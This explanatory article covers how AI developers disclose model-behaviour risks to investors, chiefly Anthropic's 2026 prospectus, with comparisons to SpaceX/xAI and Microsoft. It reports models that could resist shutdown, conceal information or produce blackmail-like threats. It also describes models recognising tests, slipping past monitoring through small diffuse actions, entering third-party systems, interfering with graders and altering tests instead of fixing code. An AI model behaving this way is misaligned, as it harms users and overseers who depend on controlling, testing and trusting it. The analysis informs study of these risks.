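# How AI companies tell investors that their models may resist shutdown, conceal information or act without permission

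## What a risk factor is and why AI companies write them

A risk factor is a passage in a company's filing that describes something that could make an investment in that company lose value. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States write risk factors for potential investors and for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Most describe ordinary commercial risks, such as losing a large customer or a lawsuit. The share of S&P 500 companies (an index of large listed US companies) that disclosed at least one material artificial intelligence (AI) risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, a guide by the law firm White & Case.

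Those passages have dealt mainly with regulation, cybersecurity and AI systems that fail or underperform. A company that builds the most capable models also has to describe the risk that its product may act against the wishes of the people who run it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Wang and Soni of Reuters, who read a draft of its prospectus in September, reported a warning that the models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", meaning actions that help keep a model running or keep its access. Anthropic's examples included attempts to "resist shutdown" and to "conceal or manipulate information", and behaviour "resembling blackmail". How much an investor can learn from such a warning depends on the document it appears in and the rules for that document.

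### The prospectus and the annual report

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the SEC on Form S-1. The part that goes to buyers is the prospectus, which covers the business, the accounts, the owners, the terms of the sale and the risks. In everyday use, "S-1" and "prospectus" are interchangeable. Once the shares trade, the company reports every year on Form 10-K and every quarter on Form 10-Q. The SEC's Regulation S-K governs the descriptive parts of all these documents, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains.

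A private AI company generally doesn't have to publish either document, because US securities law imposes these duties on companies that sell shares to the public and have them traded. For example, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 but had not listed by late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It therefore did not yet have to publish a list of risk factors.

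Corporate Compliance Insights traces the duty to write risk factors to 1964, when the SEC advised companies selling "speculative" securities to summarise the principal risks in short paragraphs. The SEC made this a requirement for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* that he and his fellow commissioners had expected the 2005 change to produce two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section has instead become, on average, one of the longest in the annual report, and Atkins called it disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers".

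A company files its risk factors and is responsible for them. Its management knows the business, but lawyers shape the wording. Law firms also publish instructions for writing them. Cooley's *Risk Factors*, for example, is one chapter of an interactive guide to drafting an S-1. An engineer at an AI company might describe a model's behaviour quite differently from the wording in the prospectus.

### What Item 105 requires

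Item 105 of Regulation S-K, which FindLaw reproduces in *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, is the rule for risk factors. It requires a company to discuss the "material factors that make an investment in the registrant or offering speculative or risky", where the registrant is the company that files. The company must organise the discussion logically, give each risk a subheading that adequately describes it, explain concisely how the risk affects the company or its shares, and write in plain English. The rule discourages risks that any company could list. A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must also include a bulleted or numbered summary of no more than two pages near the front.

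Item 105 does not require companies to give a probability or dollar estimate for any risk, or to rank the risks. It also does not expressly require them to say whether a risk has already materialised, although a company that leaves this out may face liability for a misleading statement.

The SEC introduced the summary requirement in 2020 through *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, which also made materiality the test for inclusion. The National Law Review quotes the SEC as reasoning that companies should focus on risks reasonable investors would consider important, which should reduce generic disclosure and might shorten the section. Atkins conceded that this largely failed. Some companies may have cut their text to stay under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

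According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the risk factors in Anthropic's public prospectus run to about 94 pages. That is more than six times the length at which a summary becomes compulsory. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. The summary must cover all the risk factors in two pages, so it has room for the category of risk but little room for particular behaviours.

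Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's September draft, against 48 pages on the business. For SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June 2026, they counted about 38 pages of risk factors out of 277. The comparison shows that Anthropic gave risk an unusual amount of space, but page counts are a poor measure of candour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public version, the blogger thezvi found much of the risk section technical, pro forma and repeated many times.

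### What "material" means

A fact or risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The definition goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote. National Industries, which had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its board, joined TSC in asking shareholders to approve a deal that would liquidate TSC and give its shareholders National stock. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document recommending the deal had left out facts about National's control over TSC and how favourable the terms were.

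The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court found that threshold too low and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. A shareholder who sues has to show that the missing fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, but not that it would have changed the vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, warned that under a lower threshold, managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Critics of long risk sections make much the same complaint fifty years later.

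Materiality is an objective test, applied from the investor's point of view. A model behaviour is material if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell the shares, for instance because it could drive away customers, bring lawsuits or delay the release of a model. It is not material just because it alarms AI researchers, and a behaviour of modest scientific interest could be highly material if it threatened a large source of revenue.

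*TSC* concerned facts that existed when the shareholders voted, but a risk may never come about. The standard for uncertain events comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a dispute over preliminary merger talks, which may matter a great deal to shareholders even though they may come to nothing. In the extract reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Court relied on a formula from an earlier appeals-court ruling, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, which balances the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company as a whole. The outcome depends on the facts of each case. To judge the probability of a merger, a court would look at signs of real interest, such as board resolutions and actual negotiations.

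Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces an 80% chance of a $50 million fine and a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy half its value. The expected cost is $40 million for the fine and $500 million for the accident. The Court did not prescribe this calculation, but it shows why an AI developer may have to list a behaviour that it thinks improbable.

Both the probability and the size of the harm are hard to estimate for an AI model. A home insurer can count past fires, but a developer has few past cases from which to estimate how often a model will resist shutdown when customers use it. The damage could range from a few hours of lost work to losses that no insurer would cover. The evidence of a merger's probability lay in meeting minutes and negotiations, whereas the evidence about a model's behaviour lies largely in the developer's own tests. Outsiders know these tests mainly from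 the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, test findings and safeguards.

### Informing investors and preparing a defence

Companies disclose risks because the rule requires them to. The securities lawyers Eth and Greer (2024) add in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* that informing shareholders is good practice. Companies also disclose risks to defend themselves against lawsuits. Lexis Practice Advisor describes the principle that a projection paired with an appropriate risk factor "bespeaks caution", which helps a company answer a claim that the projection misled investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that also relies on cautionary language.

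Companies have a reason to list many risks: leaving out one that later materialises may lead to a lawsuit, while adding another paragraph has little downside. Atkins spoke of companies cataloguing "nearly every conceivable contingency" to guard against lawsuits brought with hindsight. The fact that a company lists a behaviour as a risk factor is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. A detailed description that only this company could have written is better evidence that someone inside has thought about the problem.

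Atkins suggested a possible reform for each purpose. If risk factors exist to inform, the SEC or the company could publish a separate standard list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters and geopolitical trouble, for the filing to refer to. If they exist mainly for defence, the SEC could shield companies from liability for leaving out the effects of publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Neither idea would remove much from an AI developer's warnings about its own models, since few businesses share that risk. Most large companies now include passages on the everyday use of AI tools, and these look more likely to be cut. By late November 2026 the SEC had proposed new rules on executive pay but had yet to propose its reform of the risk requirements, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*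 (2026).

### Hazard statements, test findings and incidents

A company can warn about what a model might do or report what a model has done, either in a test or outside one. A model's failure to obey a shutdown command can appear in any of these three forms. The example sentences below are invented.

In a **hazard statement**, a company says that a behaviour or harm may occur, but not whether it already has. An example is *"Our models may ignore a command to shut down."* This would be accurate about the future whether the company wrote it after ten such events or none.

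A **test finding** is a behaviour observed in a controlled test, with no effect outside it. An example is *"In a controlled test, our model disabled a shutdown command."* This shows that the model can behave this way under test conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's admission that potential evaluation awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

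An **incident** is an event in which a model's behaviour affected real people or systems. A company disclosing one might write, "In May our model ignored a shutdown command and deleted a customer's records." An event that began in a test is still an incident if it had such an effect. The Los Angeles Times described cases in which AI models hacked real companies and broke into real government websites during testing.

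A single passage can combine a hazard statement with an incident. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic warned of unintended results from autonomous AI and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. A small change of verb can also turn a hazard statement into a report of something observed. Reuters reported that Anthropic's models *could* exhibit self-preserving behaviour, while the International Business Times, relying on other reports about the filing, wrote that some models *have shown* it. The second wording doesn't make clear whether the behaviour was observed in a test or in actual use.

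### The stages of Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's prospectus became public in stages, so quotations from it can come from different versions. Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* covered the public filing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the dates of the amendment and the first day of trading.

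| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft to the SEC | A short announcement without any risk factors |
| Late September | Reuters reports on a draft circulating among investors | Selected quotations |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the prospectus publicly | The full text, including the risk factors |
| 2 November | Anthropic files an amendment | Updated text with third-quarter results |
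| 19 November | The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange | The text on which the public offering rested |

During the confidential stage, SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it and can send comment letters asking the company to explain or change it. Anthropic said its submission gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier non-public draft at least 15 days before the road show, the series of meetings at which it presents the shares to investors. Anthropic set its price range on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing.

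The warnings about shutdown, concealment and blackmail were still in the filing after this process. The Straits Times found that the October filing contained the same phrases Reuters had quoted from the draft a month earlier. As a listed company, Anthropic must now also file annual reports on Form 10-K, and the first will need its own risk factors.

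## The model behaviours named in Anthropic's prospectus

In the public version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors of at least eight risks from its models' behaviour or from failures to control them. Three concern self-preservation: resisting shutdown, concealing or manipulating information, and conduct resembling blackmail. Anthropic also warned that models could enter outsiders' computer systems, recognise when someone is testing them, and turn out after release to have capabilities that nobody had found. The last two risks arise inside the company, where misaligned models could damage its code and safety research, and flaws could pass from one model to its successors.

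The wording below comes from journalists' and bloggers' coverage of the filing. They often quoted a phrase and wrote the rest of the sentence themselves, so it is sometimes unclear whether "could" or "have" is Anthropic's wording. This makes it harder to distinguish warnings about possible behaviour from reports of test findings and incidents.

### The length of the risk section

Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts them at more than 70,000 words, which would take an average reader about five hours.

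Other counts of the risk section range from about 90 pages, in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), to nearly 100, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Counts of the whole document vary far more, from roughly 300 pages in ABC News and 318 in the Los Angeles Times to 400 in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* and 409 in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, by the blogger Carpenter (2026).

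Different versions explain some of the spread, since the September draft had only about 80 pages of risk factors. But ABC News and Carpenter linked to the same copy on the SEC's website and reported totals about 100 pages apart, so they probably counted differently. A prospectus usually has separately numbered financial statements at the back, and a registration statement has further parts and exhibits after that. Someone who uses the last page number of the main text will get a lower total than someone who prints everything. The SEC also publishes filings as web pages, whose printed length depends on the reader's settings. The 93 pages of risk factors make up about 31% of the shortest total and 23% of the longest.

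### Shutdown, concealment and blackmail

Anthropic collectively calls the first three behaviours "unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviors", according to the article excerpt in Drudge Retort's *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People*. Their purpose would be to "preserve the model's continued operation or access", according to the text quoted by CBS News. The word "access" extends the warning beyond shutdown, for example to a model that tries to keep a password its operator has decided to withdraw.

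Operators can shut a model down by stopping the program that runs it, cutting off its tools or replacing it with a newer version. A model that can edit files and run commands might be able to interfere with these steps directly. One that can only write text would have to persuade people to keep it running, and CBS News describes blackmail as a way to do that.

Anthropic's filing mentions concealment twice, once as a possible behaviour and once as something its existing models do. In the passage on self-preservation, Anthropic wrote that its models could attempt to "conceal or manipulate information", according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Elsewhere, Anthropic reported that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behaviour, according to Nolan's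 (2026) summary in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic hedged the blackmail warning more heavily than the other two. It described "outputs that could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", such as "behavior resembling blackmail". Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether a language model can intend a threat as a human blackmailer does. Anthropic's wording avoids the dispute, because a message can resemble blackmail whether or not any intent is behind it.

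Some press accounts dropped the hedges. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by thezvi, listed "possible blackmail by uncontrolled models" among the risks. The hedges would make little difference to a person who received such a threat, or to the damage to Anthropic's business. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic warned that the perception of manipulation alone could lead to public concern, regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, even if nobody came to real harm.

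Reporters disagree about whether Anthropic was describing something its models have already done. CBS News, like Wang and Soni, wrote that the models "could" behave this way, while International Business Times wrote that they "have shown" such behaviour. IBTimes UK read the passage as describing advanced future systems, and added that Anthropic was not alleging that Claude behaves this way now.

"Could" is the better-supported reading because Wang and Soni worked from the prospectus itself, and none of these outlets quotes a past-tense verb from the passage. The warning therefore describes something that might happen, but this doesn't justify the reassurance in IBTimes UK, which quotes no denial from Anthropic that its models have behaved this way.

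### Entering other people's systems

Anthropic warned that a model could take actions its user never intended, such as gaining access to third-party systems. According to CBS News, it added that the consequences of "misaligned behavior" could become more severe as models gain autonomy. The warning matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to repair a customer's database might find a password for a supplier's server and use it to speed up the repair. This behaviour would be misaligned because nobody intended the intrusion, even though the agent had no hostile aim.

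Anthropic also reported in the filing that four models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had misconfigured, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. These cases began in tests, but they are incidents because they affected real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, which distinguishes these intrusions from self-preserving behaviour.

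The business harm is mainly legal liability. As IBTimes UK describes the filing, customers could sue Anthropic even over an agent they had configured, deployed or supervised themselves. Courts have yet to settle how long-standing doctrines about human decisions apply when an automated system causes an injury or creates a binding obligation. Anthropic listed bodily injury, property damage, harm to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances among the possible consequences. Its terms of use limit its liability, but it warned that these limits might not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident.

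### Recognising tests and finding capabilities late

Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" "creates" a limitation on how well the company can assess safety. Anthropic uses the present tense, and the limitation exists even if the awareness is only potential. If testers cannot rule out that a model has recognised a test, they cannot be sure that its good behaviour will continue outside the test. Anthropic gives no cause for this awareness in the quoted sentence, but Wang and Soni add that, according to AI researchers, models recognise observation more often as they become more capable, and adjust their behaviour in response.

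A model may also have abilities that its developer hasn't found. Anthropic stated as fact that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training. It described late discovery as a possibility, writing that these "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to the filing as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Testers mostly look for abilities they have thought of, while customers use the model for a far wider range of tasks. A newly found capability isn't necessarily misaligned or even harmful. For instance, a model might be unusually good at finding security holes but never attack a system unless a user asks it to.

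Anthropic said this risk could lead to safety incidents and could require it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Withdrawing a model would also affect sales, since new models, according to Anthropic, drive customer usage and therefore revenue. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Wang and Soni. Frequent releases increase revenue, but they tend to give the company less time to discover a model's capabilities before customers do.

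### Anthropic's own code, research and future models

According to the passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour by these models "could undermine that work", create vulnerabilities in the company's systems or in the training of future models, or lead to models operating outside Anthropic's intended controls. The passage presents all of these as possible results of the company's growing reliance on its models.

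According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. Diffuse misbehaviour consists of many small actions that look harmless individually. For example, a model that reviews thousands of pieces of code could approve slightly weaker security checks each time, and no single review would look suspicious.

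This part of the filing also describes events that had already happened. IBTimes UK reports that models, "including its own", have been involved in incidents in which AI systems tried to interfere with, manipulate or subvert the mechanisms that evaluate, grade or oversee models. Some AI systems that Anthropic or others had assigned to assess models also behaved in misaligned ways. These statements are among the most significant in the filing, because developers would rely on the overseeing systems to catch the other behaviours. They are also vague. Investors can't tell from "including its own" how many of the cases involved Claude. IBTimes UK doesn't make clear whether the cases happened in tests or in ordinary work, and the word "incidents" alone doesn't show that anything outside a test was affected.

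Anthropic's warning about successor models applies even if no model is misaligned. Carpenter quotes page 28 of the filing, where Anthropic wrote that "any systemic flaw, bias, or error in our current models could propagate" into later versions and compound in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Suppose a model that grades answers slightly prefers confident answers to correct ones. A new model trained on those grades learns to sound confident. If the new model then grades answers for the following version, it may favour confidence even more strongly, making each generation less accurate. Engineers who compare each version only with the one before it would see a small change every time.

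Anthropic described the harm to its business as a reduced ability to deploy "the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models". CBS News connects the warning with recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop their own successors. New models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Carpenter quotes Anthropic's warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

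In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic is unlikely to avoid this safety risk by relying less on its models, because slowing down would hurt it commercially.

### The warnings side by side

The table separates possible behaviour from anything Anthropic reported had already happened. All eight warnings concern Anthropic's own models, although some passages use general terms such as "a model".

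| Behaviour | Key words | Verb | Cause or purpose named | Business harm claimed | Quoted or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | "resist shutdown" | Could | To keep the model's operation or access | Regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits, lost reputation | CBS News |
| Concealing or manipulating information | "conceal or manipulate information" | Could; models "have become" better at concealment | The same purpose | The same harms | Wang and Soni; Nolan |
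| Conduct resembling blackmail | "behavior resembling blackmail" | Could | The same purpose | The same harms, even if nobody is hurt | Drudge Retort |
| Entering third-party systems | "misaligned behavior" | Could; four models have done so | Misalignment; in the four cases, also a misconfigured test | Legal liability | CBS News; IBTimes UK |
| Recognising tests | "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" | "Creates" | None in the quoted sentence | A weaker assessment of safety | Wang and Soni |
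| Capabilities found after release | "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" | May | Unexpected development during training | Safety incidents; cost of withdrawing or retraining models | The New Republic |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's code and research | "could undermine that work" | Could; models have tried to interfere with oversight | Reliance on models for code and research | Vulnerabilities, models outside intended controls | Nolan; IBTimes UK |
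| Flaws passed to successors | "could propagate into the next versions" | Could | Current models help build later ones | Reduced ability to deploy advanced models | Carpenter |

Anthropic describes blackmail and resistance to shutdown, the behaviours that made the headlines, as things its models might do. It reports less dramatic developments as fact, saying that models have entered other organisations' systems, tried to interfere with oversight and become better at concealment.

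### The declining ability to measure alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and actions match what its developer intended. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that models have already become better at getting around safety techniques, and that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" as a result.

Developers measure alignment by putting models in test situations, monitoring them in use and having other models grade their behaviour. Each method can fail because of one of the behaviours Anthropic named. A model that recognises tests can behave better in them than elsewhere, a model that conceals its objectives can evade monitoring, and a misaligned grader can pass a model that should fail.

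A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect of evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it believes they are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 5% of all tests. If a later version recognises 90% of the tests, the observed rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. A developer that looked only at the test results would conclude that the new version was five times safer.

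Better test results can therefore mean that a model is safer or that it has become harder to test. Anthropic warned that distorted evaluations could lead it to release models whose behaviour it cannot adequately verify, according to IBTimes UK. If measurement gets worse, Anthropic could also honestly disclose fewer test findings each year while the underlying risk stayed the same or grew.

Anthropic said it is developing more sophisticated techniques, but that its evaluation, monitoring and control measures could still become less effective as models become more capable. Whether the techniques keep up depends partly on how much it spends on them. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research in the draft prospectus. Anthropic described the work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, and said that safety competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds. Wang and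 Soni also report that the company said in September, outside the filing, that safety work had taken up about 6% of its AI research computing during one sample week in July. One week is weak evidence about a whole year, and the figure leaves out staff costs.

### The link to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"

Anthropic's most widely quoted warning concerns AI in general. ABC News quotes the company's statement that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic considered the danger greatest for systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy".

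The link with the named behaviours is autonomy. Anthropic wrote that AI systems are already becoming capable of "taking consequential actions with less human oversight", and that such systems could cause harm because of "misalignment with human intentions, errors in objective specification, or self-preserving behaviors". Errors in objective specification are goals that fail to capture what the developer wanted. For instance, a developer might reward a model for passing software tests, and the model might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the software. The third term also appears in the passage on shutdown and blackmail. Any of the three could lead a system to "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

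In these passages, resistance to shutdown would lead to a catastrophe only if the system also had enough autonomy to act without approval and enough reach to do harm at scale. If a model evaded shutdown in a single office program, a customer might lose a day's work. The same tendency would be far more dangerous in a system that controlled important infrastructure or could copy itself onto other computers, because people would have fewer chances to stop it. The quoted passages don't describe this progression step by step or include an estimate of how likely it is.

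The warning also applies only if appropriate safeguards are lacking, and other parts of the filing suggest that Anthropic cannot be sure of having them. The company wrote that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". In a second version of the existential warning, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic described risks to "society" and said that it tries to reduce them, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Companies routinely include such disclaimers in securities filings, even about new products and factory openings, so the admission that people or models have already got past the safeguards is more informative.

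A serious incident involving any company's frontier AI (the most capable systems of the time) could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic's business could therefore suffer even if its own models were not at fault, so its investors are also exposed to its competitors' safety practices.

thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". Existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, he observes, and Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters so that it sounds like a normal company. The wording supports him on the grammar. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, which tells investors that some people are worried but not whether the management agrees with them.

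People at Anthropic have been much more specific in public. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Even without such figures, the warning is extreme for a prospectus. Wang and Soni wrote that few if any other companies have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

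### Misuse by people

The existential warning combines misalignment with misuse, but the two are different risks. In misuse, a person has the harmful aim and the model helps to carry it out, so a perfectly obedient model could be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic named "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" as examples, according to Nolan, and wrote that bad actors have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to do the same, according to ABC News. Having a capability doesn't mean that anyone has used it to build a weapon. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could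 have contributed to biological weapons, according to Boston 25 News. Refusing harmful requests and limiting who can use a model are defences against misuse, but they offer much less protection against a model that acts wrongly while it carries out a legitimate task.

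## How other companies word the same risks

The risk factors in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) warn investors about faulty answers, misuse and new AI laws, but not that a model might work against its operator by resisting shutdown, hiding its aims or threatening someone to stay in use. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, is the closest comparison to Anthropic because both companies build frontier models and wrote their prospectuses under the same rules. SpaceX filed publicly on 20 May 2026, according to the form's cover, five months before Anthropic did.

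### Grok's less restricted modes

SpaceX's most specific warning about Grok concerns two features it built deliberately, a "Spicy" mode for generating images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. In its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX wrote that these modes present "heightened risks", including explicit content, deceptive outputs and images of people who did not consent to them. It said the modes could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it can distribute its products.

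A model in one of these modes does roughly what its developer and its user want. The risk comes from what SpaceX permits, so a more obedient model would not reduce it. Anthropic, by contrast, warns about self-preserving behaviour, in which a model does something that nobody permitted.

The matching passage in SpaceX's confidential draft registration statement, the *DRS*, does not include the paragraph on the two modes. SpaceX also said in the draft that it had "received inquiries" about allegations that people used its products to make sexualised images of children and of non-consenting adults, but in the amended prospectus it said it was "subject to investigations and inquiries". SEC staff may have asked for these changes, or SpaceX's lawyers may have made them as the investigations progressed.

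SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, and said this "has occurred in the past". Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out the whole company or only xAI. The difference matters to investors because SpaceX's satellite internet business, which needs licences in each country, earned an operating profit of $1.19 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the AI business lost $2.47 billion.

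Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called SpaceX's disclosures about Grok's legal risks "unvarnished". That is fair for the passages on regulators and lawsuits, in which SpaceX named the Irish data protection authority, gave the month the authority's inquiry began and acknowledged class actions. SpaceX was much less specific about what a model might do unprompted.

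### Deception, agents and unauthorised access

Several phrases in SpaceX's risk factors are broad enough to cover a model that acts against instructions, although SpaceX may have meant something else by them.

| SpaceX's wording | Where it appears | Could it cover a model acting against instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI deception" | A list of content and legal risks | Possibly, but SpaceX doesn't define the term |
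| "misrepresent, mislead" | A list of flaws in AI output, with bias and errors | Loosely, since an honest mistake can also mislead |
| "other issues related to AI agents" | A passage on cybersecurity | Yes, along with almost any other problem with agents |
| "unauthorized access to, users' computer systems" | Possible results of using AI | Yes, but also an attack by a person |
| "improper purposes" | A passage on third parties who use the technology | No, this is misuse |

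SpaceX's closest phrase to Anthropic's warning about concealment is "AI deception". It appears in a list between "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and "consumer protection and notification". AI researchers use "deception" to mean that a model creates false beliefs in people, often to achieve some goal. In consumer law, it usually means that a company has misled its customers, for instance by hiding that they are talking to a machine. Either meaning would fit the list. The phrase was already in the confidential draft, and SpaceX did not explain it in the later version.

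SpaceX's reference to agents follows "prompt injection, hallucinations, errors". In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. SpaceX then added "other issues", which could include an agent deleting a customer's files or refusing to stop. Investors who didn't know about these possibilities would not learn about them from that phrase.

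SpaceX also warned that use of its AI products may lead to unauthorised access to users' computers, but it didn't say who or what would gain access. A criminal might exploit a weakness in Grok, or an agent might exceed its permissions, and these risks call for different defences. Anthropic attributed the equivalent risk to the model itself.

In the same part of the prospectus, SpaceX said it may lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties". This risk concerns control over the people who use its models. SpaceX said third parties had already used AI for improper purposes, and it listed phishing and other cyberattacks among the possible misuses.

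SpaceX's introduction to its risk factors makes it harder to tell hazard statements from incidents. The company wrote that references to past events are "by way of example only" and are not a representation about whether the risks "have or have not occurred in the past". Any hazard statement leaves open whether the risk has already occurred, but SpaceX stated this explicitly.

The two developers also emphasize different risks to investors. Anthropic warned that AI may become powerful enough to threaten humanity, while SpaceX warned that it may not be useful enough to repay the investment. SpaceX wrote that the "commercial value proposition of frontier AI models remains largely unproven" and that nobody knows how long larger models will keep improving. It mentioned harm to society mainly as a matter of perception, writing that governments might restrict AI or there might be unrest if people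 came to see it as "significantly disruptive to society".

SpaceX presented even its plan to run AI hardware on satellites only as an engineering and commercial risk. The company warned that the equipment "will not be readily accessible" once in orbit, which would make repairs difficult. Nobody could disconnect the hardware by hand either, although operators on the ground might still be able to turn off a satellite or stop its software remotely. SpaceX didn't discuss shutting down a model in orbit.

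### Microsoft, Alphabet and exposure to other developers

Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, are far larger businesses, and AI is one of their many sources of risk. Their headings for AI risks tend to describe what could happen to the business rather than what a model might do.

Microsoft begins the AI risk factor in its fiscal 2025 annual report by warning that "issues in the development, deployment, and use of AI" could cause reputational harm, competitive harm or liability. This wording attributes the problem to human decisions, since people develop, deploy and use AI. It is broad enough to include a misaligned model, but it gives an investor no reason to think of one. Microsoft then discusses its algorithms and training methods.

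The passage extends the risk to other developers. Microsoft wrote that the AI in its products may come from "others, including our strategic partner, OpenAI". A failure in an OpenAI model could harm Microsoft's customers and reputation even if Microsoft's engineers made no mistake. Microsoft warns only in general terms about depending on a supplier and doesn't specify how an OpenAI model might fail.

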